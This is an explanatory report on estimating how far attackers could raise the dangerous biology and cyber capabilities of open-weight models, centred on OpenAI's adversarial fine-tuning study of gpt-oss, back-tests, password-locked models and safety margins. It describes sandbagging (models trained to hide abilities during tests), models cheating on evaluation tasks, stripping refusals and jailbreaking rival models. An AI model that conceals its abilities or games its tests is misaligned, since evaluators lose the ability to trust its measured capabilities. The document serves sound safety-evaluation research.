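Specialists may get far more from a model than the people a threshold covers. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, concerns help for novices. The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

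Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). Before the trial, Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but many participants struggled to get accurate answers from them, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image. A specialist who already knew how to do the work could have completed the sequence with or without a model, so their score would have been a very loose upper bound for these novices.

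The low scores do not show that retrofits would add little, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case or what models can do with additional scaffolds and tools.

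An assessor could get a tighter bound for novices by pairing each one with someone who is very good at prompting the model but knows no biology. This helper would ask the follow-up questions and upload the photographs. That would approximate a better interface or novices with more practice, without adding the laboratory skill that makes a specialist's score hard to interpret.

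## A worked case: OpenAI's ceiling estimate for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The same day it published the study by Wallace and colleagues, which estimates how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The argument relies on o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. If X is that threshold, the claim is

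s(any attacker's gpt-oss) ≤ s(OpenAI's further-trained gpt-oss) ≤ s(o3) < X

OpenAI measured the two scores in the middle. The first inequality assumes dominance, and the last one depends on OpenAI's earlier verdict on o3.

### Building the retrofit

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. They then took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

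Budget alone does not separate these two kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million Nvidia H100 hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption that attackers cannot start from scratch therefore depends more on their limited expertise and data than on their limited money.

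Wallace and colleagues first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refuses a dangerous request and scores about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained the model further in two domains:

- For biology, they trained it with a web browser on public and internal question sets, and on laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. Early experiments had shown that finding such errors was the skill on which the model was furthest behind human experts.
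- For cybersecurity, they trained it with a terminal and a browser on 264 hacking exercises, mostly at high-school and college level. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third category it tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was far from that threshold and further training would not help much.

Building the retrofit avoids the main weakness of using a sibling model as a proxy, because the tested system has the released model's own knowledge and reasoning. But the results cover only the retrofits the assessor built. OpenAI's versions did not include an image encoder, an extended context window or a team of cooperating agents.

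### What each stand-in replaced

| What OpenAI tested | What it stood in for | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, further trained by OpenAI's own team | The same model in the hands of the most skilled attackers | Too low if anyone later does better |
| o3 without refusals | What attackers can get out of o3 by misusing it | Too high if their methods only partly work |
| Perplexity Deep Research | DeepSeek R1 with a browsing tool | Too low if a better tool exists |
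| o4-mini without refusals | gpt-oss with more biology in its training data | Too low if the missing data was the most hazardous part |

The phrase "upper-bound proxy" refers only to o3. An attacker might trick o3 into answering, or split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Neither method makes the model more capable, so a version of o3 that answers everything should do at least as well. An attacker with a much better scaffold than OpenAI's could still exceed that version's results. In the cybersecurity tests, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time.

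This proxy is less suitable for estimating how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers already have. Suppose attackers can score 40 using o3, o3 without refusals scores 60, and the further-trained gpt-oss scores 55. Compared with o3 without refusals, gpt-oss would then appear to add nothing, although it would give those attackers 15 more points. This doesn't affect the threshold argument, because OpenAI judges its own models with their refusals removed.

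OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. An outsider might restore what was missing through further training. Wallace and colleagues did not try this, but their comparison with o4-mini addresses the possibility. OpenAI had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, which matches gpt-oss on general tests, so o4-mini should have done better on biology. It scored about the same after Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals.

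OpenAI concludes that adding biology data back may not give attackers quick gains. But it also lists the documents it filtered out as a possible source of further ability, and o4-mini is evidence only about the effect of halving the biology data. A model trained without any filter would have been a better stand-in.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests. The table compares the further-trained gpt-oss-120b with human experts, o3 and three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

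| Test | Expert baseline (%) | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | about 20 | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80 | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54 | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
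| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4 | Below | Below | Clearly above |

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. Almost any attacker could add a browser, so much of the gain doesn't need a seven-figure budget. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts at each question did not help on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting test, the only test for which Wallace and colleagues report results for this method.

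SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the further-trained model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks and probed it by hand, and OpenAI reports that it fell short of o3 in reliability and depth.

The gap between gpt-oss and o3 is small. On tacit knowledge, the model card puts o3 ahead, while Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss ahead by one point. They tested slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference could easily be noise. On this test, o3 was not clearly an upper bound even for the retrofit that OpenAI itself built.

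The judgement that o3 was below "High" also had little room for error. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. That judgement, and the same one about gpt-oss, therefore depended heavily on ProtocolQA. The test has 108 questions, so a score near 40 per cent has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

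OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench partly to strengthen this evidence. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that do not appear online, then described what happens when someone gets a step wrong. The baseline of 36.4 per cent is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and no model reached it. A second test of the same skill makes the result more convincing, but both tests concern mistakes in written procedures.

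### The virology questions without pictures

The full Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, and the average expert scores 22 per cent. Many questions require a laboratory image, which gpt-oss cannot process, so Wallace and colleagues gave every model only the 101 that don't need one. This made the comparison fair but left out 69 per cent of the test.

As an invented example, suppose gpt-oss answered 40 of the 101 text-only questions correctly. A version with vision that did equally well on those questions could score anywhere from 12 per cent on the full test, if it failed every image question, to 81 per cent, if it answered every one correctly. The text-only result gives very little indication of where in that range a real retrofit would fall.

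The model card also mentions a run on the final 322-question set and describes an older version with 350 questions. But both sets include image questions, which gpt-oss could have answered only by guessing from the text.

OpenAI treats the model's lack of vision as limiting its risk, writing that the text-only design "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts". That was true of the released model, but outsiders had added vision to gpt-oss-20b before the end of the month.

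OpenAI had two stand-ins available for gpt-oss with vision, but Wallace and colleagues used neither to estimate what vision would add. One was o3, which accepts images and had scored above gpt-oss on most of the text-based biology tests. Its score on all 322 questions, with refusals removed, would have been a first estimate of the ceiling. The other was the further-trained gpt-oss, given virologists' descriptions of the images in the 221 remaining questions.

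### Results in cybersecurity

Further training did little to improve cybersecurity performance. The score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and the model card reports it as three points below o3's. OpenAI ran each exercise 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

The two changes that had helped in biology did not help with the hacking exercises. The original model never refused them, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. OpenAI had blocked every site where it found solutions to the exercises. This was necessary to prevent cheating, but it may also have hidden some pages that a real attacker could use.

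Wallace and colleagues tried three other ways to raise the score. They trained the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, had it propose several next steps and choose among them, and let it retry whole exercises. They report that none of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3.

The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In one, an online shop, the model has to exploit several weaknesses in turn and move between machines. Every model scored 0 per cent without hints. OpenAI's accounts of the runs with hints differ. Wallace and colleagues write that models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but the model card states that no model solved any range even with hints.

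Since o3 also scored zero on the ranges, the results cannot show that gpt-oss is weaker than o3. They are evidence that both models lacked important skills, if a competent person could have passed. Wallace and colleagues expect that a professional could solve all five ranges, but they did not have one try.

A score of zero also leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI ran 30 trials, and a model that succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time would still fail all 30 about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker with 12 independent attempts would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The model failed on all five ranges, so its success rate is probably not that high overall, but it could be on one of them.

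### How many attempts would be enough

Attackers can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level exercises. They fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is below 1, later attempts add less, because a model that failed an exercise once tends to fail it again in the same way.

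Setting the score to 75 and solving for k gives

k = [ln 0.25 / ln(1 − p)]^(1/α)

Their fitted values gave 367 attempts. The result depends heavily on α, as the table shows for an invented p of 0.2.

| α | Attempts needed for 75% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 0.35 | 185 |
| 0.31 | about 360 |
| 0.28 | about 680 |

A change in α from 0.31 to 0.35, which could easily come from noise in the data, halves the number of attempts.

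The extrapolation makes several assumptions:

- The curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. If the fit used the 16 runs per exercise that the model card describes, 367 is about 23 times as many attempts as OpenAI observed.
- The model can eventually solve every exercise, because the formula approaches 100 per cent as k grows. If gpt-oss could never solve half of them, no number of attempts would take it to 75 per cent. For an upper bound, this error is on the safe side.
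- Every attempt starts afresh with the same model and software. A real attacker would read the failed attempts, change the instructions and try again, and would probably need fewer attempts.

The number of attempts needed also depends on the target. According to a chart caption in the study, 50 per cent is the level of a human professional, and reaching it would take hundreds of attempts. Under the formula, going from 50 to 75 per cent multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/α), which is at least 2 when α is 1 or less. If 75 per cent takes 367 attempts, 50 per cent takes at most 184, and only about 40 if α is 0.31.

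Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group working in private, for example one searching open-source code for flaws. They expect the need for so many attempts to deter attackers who are trying to stay hidden on a live system. The figure of 367 attempts is therefore a ceiling for attackers trying to stay hidden, but not for well-funded groups working in private.

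### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models that people could already download. The comparison models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, got no further training, and they had no browser in OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

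Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unequal, but say that most of the differences favour their own model. If a rival still scores higher, they can be more confident that the rival is more capable.

The reply is sound but incomplete. If the rivals had received the same extra training and tools, they would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss would have added even less than the results suggest. But where gpt-oss is ahead, as on TroubleshootingBench, its lead may come from that extra training and those tools. Comparing the models also doesn't show how far any of them is from the threshold. Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small increases can add up over successive releases.

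### The four conditions for dominance

To show that no attacker's version of gpt-oss would beat OpenAI's, an assessor has to compare individual skills, the use of those skills together, elicitation and the choice of tasks.

OpenAI's training team was probably better than almost any attacker at reinforcement learning, but its data was weaker. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete, with many cryptography exercises but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A biotechnology company might have far better data. METR points out that OpenAI's threat model did not include a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result for others to build on. The model's inability to process images is a more basic gap, because no amount of training on text could fix it.

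OpenAI's estimate partly covers skills used together. OpenAI trained the model and its tools as one system, and attaching an oracle tool to an untrained model would not have tested that combination. But Wallace and colleagues gave the model only basic tools, and they cite earlier work in which software that tracks progress and hands subtasks to other agents improved performance. Outside reviewers recommended that OpenAI let the model choose among several candidate answers or actions in every evaluation. OpenAI only partly followed this recommendation, because it expected little gain.

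The estimate's elicitation is weakest in cybersecurity. Many of the model's failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, wasting time on slow commands, making tool calls that the software could not read, and giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gains from more hacking practice to these failures. But under METR's 2024 guidelines, some of them would count as spurious, and evaluators would fix them. The model was only three points behind o3, so ordinary engineering could have closed the gap.

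Better software would probably raise o3's score too, which might keep the two models in the same order. But OpenAI judged o3 to be below "High" in tests with 2025 software. If both models improve, o3 can stay ahead of gpt-oss while gpt-oss moves closer to the threshold.

The test tasks only partly resemble the dangerous ones. Most of the biology tests are harmless proxies, and the long-form questions are the only ones the released model often refused. The hacking exercises are much simpler than attacks on real companies. A low score on an easier task is still good evidence that a model lacks the skill, so this mismatch matters more in biology, where the scores were close to those of experts, than on the cyber ranges.

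OpenAI also doesn't state how long its estimate should hold. Its threat model specifies the attacker's skill, infrastructure and budget but omits the time horizon, one of Zhang's six attributes. The evidence supports a fairly narrow claim, that around August 2025 a strong team working with text, a browser and a terminal could not make gpt-oss-120b clearly more capable than o3. It is much weaker evidence about what people could do with the same weights two years later.

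### Outside reviewers

Before training the final versions, OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published on AI agents that exploit software flaws. The draft included early results from applying the same training to o4-mini. OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent.

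Reviewers asked OpenAI to calculate the combined score of a stronger closed model and an open model, since an attacker could use the closed model for every question it will answer and the open model for the rest. OpenAI rejected this recommendation, replying that closed models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, so the calculation would show little. That is probably right about the proxy questions, but the pair would help an attacker with the dangerous questions that closed models do refuse, and most of these tests don't contain such questions.

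METR made 17 of the recommendations. According to its table, OpenAI carried out five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests, so the review improved the training more than it widened the testing. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or the case for releasing it.

METR's main remaining concern was the "High" threshold. OpenAI has not published what a model must score to reach it. OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the "High" threshold.

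METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its review before publication. According to METR, this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

### Whether other developers have repeated it

Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide other developers. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests with adversarial further training a necessary step before an open-weight release, citing the gpt-oss study as an example. Z.ai helped to write that recommendation. Tse and colleagues' account of Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 does not mention such training.

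No other developer of open-weight models appears to have published a comparable test. Cost may be one reason, since the method needs a skilled training team, specialist data and a lot of computing power. Other developers may also have run such tests privately, as OpenAI did with o4-mini before it published anything about gpt-oss.

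## Checking stand-ins against later retrofits and setting a margin

In August 2025 OpenAI had to assume that no outsider would make gpt-oss much more capable than the version OpenAI had further trained itself. Once people have had a year or two to work on a model, an assessor can check such an assumption with a back-test, which compares the earlier stand-in's score with the score of the retrofit that people later built. If the stand-in scored lower, the gap indicates how much margin the next assessment needs.

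METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines recommend this kind of check for the safety margin that evaluators declare. Ideally, METR says, another team then tries to improve the model's score significantly, and someone later compares the projected performance with what agents achieve.

### Running a back-test

1. Choose the released models by a rule fixed in advance, such as every open-weight model above a certain size from 2024. Picking models because they have famous retrofits would bias the result.
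2. Freeze the stand-ins. For each model, use only the siblings, tools and scaffolds that an assessor could have used on the release date.
3. Collect the retrofits that people built afterwards, and record when each one appeared, who built it and roughly what it cost.
4. Run the stand-ins and the retrofits on the same tasks, with the same scoring rules and number of attempts.
5. Report how often a retrofit beat the stand-in and by how much, separately for each kind of stand-in and each year after release.

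For one model M, one task T and one stand-in P, the result is

d = max s(M + r, T) − s(P, T)

where the maximum runs over the retrofits that people have actually built. If d is positive, the stand-in's score was too low to be an upper bound. If d is far below zero, the bound was loose.

Published scores give a first idea of how large d is. The best outside extension of Llama 3 8B beat Meta's own long-context version by 4.6 points at 128,000 tokens, whereas Kimi K2.6 scored more than 20 points above GLM-5.2 with added vision. But the Llama comparison breaks the freezing rule, because Meta released its long-context version three months after Llama 3.

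Freezing is the hardest step to do faithfully. The developer may have withdrawn a closed sibling model, a tester who has seen later scaffolds will write a better "2024 scaffold" than anyone wrote in 2024, and the experts who help the model have learned from newer systems. The best remedy is for today's assessors to save everything a later back-test will need, including the exact model versions, scaffold code, experts' notes and every answer.

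Some of the tasks should be unpublished. The builders of a later retrofit may have trained it on a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, which would make the stand-in look worse than it was.

### How a back-test can mislead

The back-test will have few cases. Suppose it covers eight models, and within a year of release the best retrofit beat the stand-in for two of them, by 3 and 9 points. If the next model resembles the earlier ones, the chance that its shortfall exceeds the worst of n past shortfalls is about 1 in n + 1, so the chance of a shortfall above 9 points is about 1 in 9. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take 19 models. Even if no retrofit had beaten any of the eight stand-ins, the true rate at which retrofits beat stand-ins could be as high as 31 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

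A back-test also includes only published retrofits, and a criminal group or a company may have privately built a better one. A model that nobody tried to extend is an even bigger problem, because its stand-in appears to have worked even though nobody tested it. The assessor should leave such models out or have a team spend a fixed budget on building a retrofit, which amounts to METR's suggestion of a second team.

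Most published retrofits are built for harmless purposes, and their builders report scores on general benchmarks such as MMMU, which are weak evidence about laboratory work. Whoever holds the original dangerous-capability tests, or their harmless proxies, should download the retrofits and run those tests on them.

Scoring rules can also determine the outcome, as one of METR's forecasts shows. In November 2025 METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and projected a worst case for OpenAI's models of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To get the worst case, METR simulated many combinations of starting point and past growth rate, allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model for some time before release, and took a value that only 2.5 per cent of the simulations exceeded.

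METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol can be roughly compared with the projection. The lowest estimate, which counted cheating as failure, is within the projection, while the highest, which counted cheating as success, is at least 20 times as long as the projected worst case. In November, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Anyone back-testing a projection should therefore decide how to treat cheating before looking at later results.

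### Hiding a known ability and trying to recover it

A back-test takes at least a year, but an assessor can check right away whether the testers have fully elicited the stand-in, which is one condition for dominance. METR's guidelines suggest using a password-locked model for this. The people who added the lock know how well the model does with the password, so they can see how much of that ability an elicitation method recovers without it.

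Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. The hidden abilities included writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The team then tried to recover each ability by further training.

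With high-quality examples, it was easy to recover the locked model's hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of it, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. But when the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples it received. That could easily happen with dangerous tasks, because an assessor may not have anyone who can demonstrate them well.

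Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't supply one. This recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks. It worked less well on maths because the model started out imitating a very weak model, so it almost never reached a correct solution and there was little to reward.

An assessor can express the result as a fraction recovered:

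R = (e − w) / (f − w)

Here w is the score without the password, f is the score with it, and e is the score after elicitation. With invented scores of w = 20, f = 60 and e = 52, R is 0.8 and the elicitation missed 8 points. To use this on a sibling model, the assessor locks a copy, gives it to the testers without the password and has them run their whole procedure. This requires the sibling to be open-weight or its developer to make the locked copy.

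The check covers only abilities that the right prompt could bring out, so it doesn't measure gains from added tools, better scaffolds or training that teaches new skills, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out. A locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason. In a small experiment, models trained with the lock from the beginning took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it afterwards.

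A later paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), supports both the method and the caution. One team hid abilities in some of a set of models, and another team tried to find out which models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the test task recovered the full performance of every locked model. Training that only removed refusals did not work, so an assessor who only removes a sibling's refusals could still underestimate its abilities.

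The same training also raised the scores of some models that had no lock, which made it hard for Taylor and colleagues to tell which models were concealing something. This is not a problem for an upper bound, because the assessor wants the highest score whatever the reason for it.

*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports a technique that fully restored the hidden ability in three models, even with a wrong password. Unlocking a model is therefore weak evidence that the elicitation is good enough, though failing to unlock it is strong evidence that it isn't. Researchers are trying to make harder locks. For example, one of the models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) had further training meant to change its internal processing, as well as its answers, when the password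 is missing. An assessor should therefore try more than one kind of lock.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To add a margin for improvements that nobody has made yet, an assessor needs some idea of how large such improvements usually are. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for them. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computing C.
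2. Add the improvement, such as a web browser, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of training computing with which the same kind of model would reach p* without the improvement.

The compute-equivalent gain is then

CEG = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on that test as much as training the model with five times the computing would have. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The further training the improvements needed typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The table shows some of the survey's estimates.

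| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost (share of original) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one data set; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
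| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on some tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent scaffold) | Over 10 on short coding problems | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who may have chosen tests that favoured their own methods. Most of the gains are lower bounds, found by identifying a small model that beats a larger one when only the small one has the improvement. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the step-by-step estimate with newer models, the gains were much smaller. A cruder method, which extrapolates from a few models, gave one combination of improvements a gain of 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and they call some of this method's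 estimates implausibly high.

The survey is also old, covering mostly models from 2020 to 2023, which developers often released without training in tool use or step-by-step reasoning. Developers now do much of this training themselves, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to browse and run code, so outsiders have less to add.

The unit has no meaning for some retrofits. No amount of extra training on text would let GLM-5.2 read a photograph, so C′ does not exist for an image adapter. Davidson and colleagues note the same problem with many agent scaffolds, because a bare model cannot run code or browse the web. The assessor needs a back-test for retrofits like these.

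Where the unit does apply, the assessor can convert it into points on a test:

margin = k × log₁₀ CEG

where k is the number of points that the model family gains from ten times as much training computing. If k is 10 (an invented figure), a gain of 5 is worth about 7 points and a gain of 20 about 13. The relation is reasonable only over a limited range, since a score cannot rise above 100 per cent.

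#### How the gain grows with time

To say how long a claim will hold, an assessor needs to know how fast the gains accumulate, which a survey at one date doesn't show. Eli Lifland and Joel Becker, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, extended the survey to estimate a trend. They started from the premise that a system built on a fixed model becomes more capable over the years as people add improvements, and that any assessment of publishing a model's weights should take this into account.

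If the gain multiplies by g each year, the margin for t years is

k × t × log₁₀ g

If k is 10 and g is 3, both invented values, the margin grows by about 5 points a year. Lifland and Becker call their estimates of the rate "very rough" and say the existing data is insufficient. They want experiments on how well different improvements combine, and direct measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities instead of averages over ordinary tasks.

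Davidson and colleagues suspect that improvements aimed at the same task give diminishing returns, so that multiplying their separate gains overstates the total. That error is safe for an upper bound. But some combined retrofits depend on each other, and multiplying their separate gains then understates the total.

#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results vary too widely to support a single factor. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, its estimated time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. Tokens beyond 5 million per attempt helped only modestly. The gains from OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss on hacking exercises and from METR's 2024 scaffold improvements could have been due to chance. By contrast, changing the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

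An assessor can't tell in advance which of these cases a new model will resemble. The 2023 figures are too uncertain to be the only basis for a margin, but they are a useful warning that cheap additions can improve a model a lot, and a rough check on a margin based on other evidence.

Faults in the test can also use up part of the margin. METR found seven problematic tasks among those that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed, and excluding them raised the model's time horizon by 28 per cent, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR's uncertainty range was much wider, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But those tasks would have led an assessor whose threshold was only 20 per cent above the measured score to conclude wrongly that the model was below it.

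### Working out a margin

The numbers in this example are invented. The released model, which cannot see images, attempts a laboratory planning task 50 times using perfect descriptions of the images and fails every time. The threshold is a success rate of 20 per cent per attempt.

Zero successes do not show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

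p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent. The assessor then adds the worst shortfall from the back-test of eight models, which was 9 points.

| Step | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Measured, 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Highest rate compatible with that result | 6% |
| After adding the worst shortfall | 15% |
| Threshold | 20% |

The total is below the threshold, so the assessor can claim that retrofits will stay below it. The claim lasts for one year because the back-test followed each model for that long. If later improvements add 5 points a year, the total would reach 20 per cent after two years, so the assessor should set the expiry date well before then.

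Adding points is simple but can go wrong near zero. A shortfall of 9 points might come from a stand-in that scored 40 per cent and a retrofit that scored 49, or from scores of 4 and 13. The second is a much larger improvement because it more than triples the success rate. The assessor can account for this by comparing the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 40 to 49 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which would raise a rate of 6 per cent to only about 8. Going from 4 to 13 per cent multiplies them by about 3.6, which would raise 6 per cent to about 19. That leaves the example almost no room below the threshold, and the assessor should use this larger figure.

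The threshold must also include the number of attempts allowed. At 15 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 80 per cent. Keeping that chance below 20 per cent requires a rate of no more than 2.2 per cent per attempt. To show that a model meets this limit, an assessor would need to see it fail about 135 times in a row, even with no margin for later improvements. A test with 50 attempts is therefore too small to show that a model is safe from an attacker who keeps trying.

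If a password-locked check showed that the testers missed 8 points, the assessor may have to add those as well, bringing the total to 23 per cent. But if elicitation was equally weak for the stand-ins in the back-test, the 9 points already include that loss, and adding 8 more would count it twice.

Davidson and colleagues describe another way to build in a margin: making the test easier to "pass". They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Under that rule, the 15 per cent in the example would count as a pass. An assessor who can choose between rules after seeing the result can therefore reach either conclusion. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI guards against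 this by requiring companies to set acceptable levels of risk in advance.

Davidson and colleagues also say that developers may need a smaller margin if they monitor how people use a model and can stop risky additions. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so it needs a larger margin than the developer of a closed model with the same score.

### Wording the claim

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful example, although it concerns a closed system. It limits its conclusion to the next six months and to two dangers: AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research, and AI systems that survive and spread without human help. It lists risks that METR did not assess, such as chemical and biological weapons. The report sets out what OpenAI told METR, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and makes clear that METR did not verify these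 statements. It also names developments that could make the forecast wrong, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing.

A claim about an open-weight model also has to name the retrofits and the people who might build them. The EU's Code points the same way. Its Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For the invented example, the claim might read:

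> Before 1 December 2027, no team of up to five engineers with $1 million will be able to use an image adapter, document search tool or published agent scaffold to raise model M's success rate on task T above 20 per cent per attempt. M failed all 50 attempts when given expert image descriptions and the relevant documents. The estimate allows 6 percentage points for chance and 9 for the most that a stand-in fell short of a later retrofit in a back-test of eight models. It does not cover further training on unpublished laboratory data, larger budgets or repeated attempts.

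The assessor should publish the back-test and the test settings with the claim. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two reporting standards that METR staff helped to write and that can serve as checklists. STREAM covers the information companies should share to show that an evaluation was rigorous, and currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

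The claim also needs a list of events that lead to a new test before the expiry date, such as:

- someone publishes a retrofit that scores within 5 points of the stand-in on a public version of the task
- a new encoder, scaffold or training method appears that would have changed the stand-in's score
- costs fall so far that the named team could afford much more than the assessor assumed
- a statement by the developer on which the claim depends turns out to be wrong
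- a new back-test finds a shortfall larger than 9 points.

Each stand-in also has its own typical failure, and the signs in this table can be added to the list. Several of these signs are visible before release, and an assessor who sees one should fix the stand-in first.

| Stand-in | Retrofit it can bound | Main failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal sibling | Added image input | It reasons less well than the released model | The released model beats it on text-only versions of the task |
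| Long-context sibling | A longer context window | It loses accuracy near its own limit | Its score drops sharply at the last doubling of input length |
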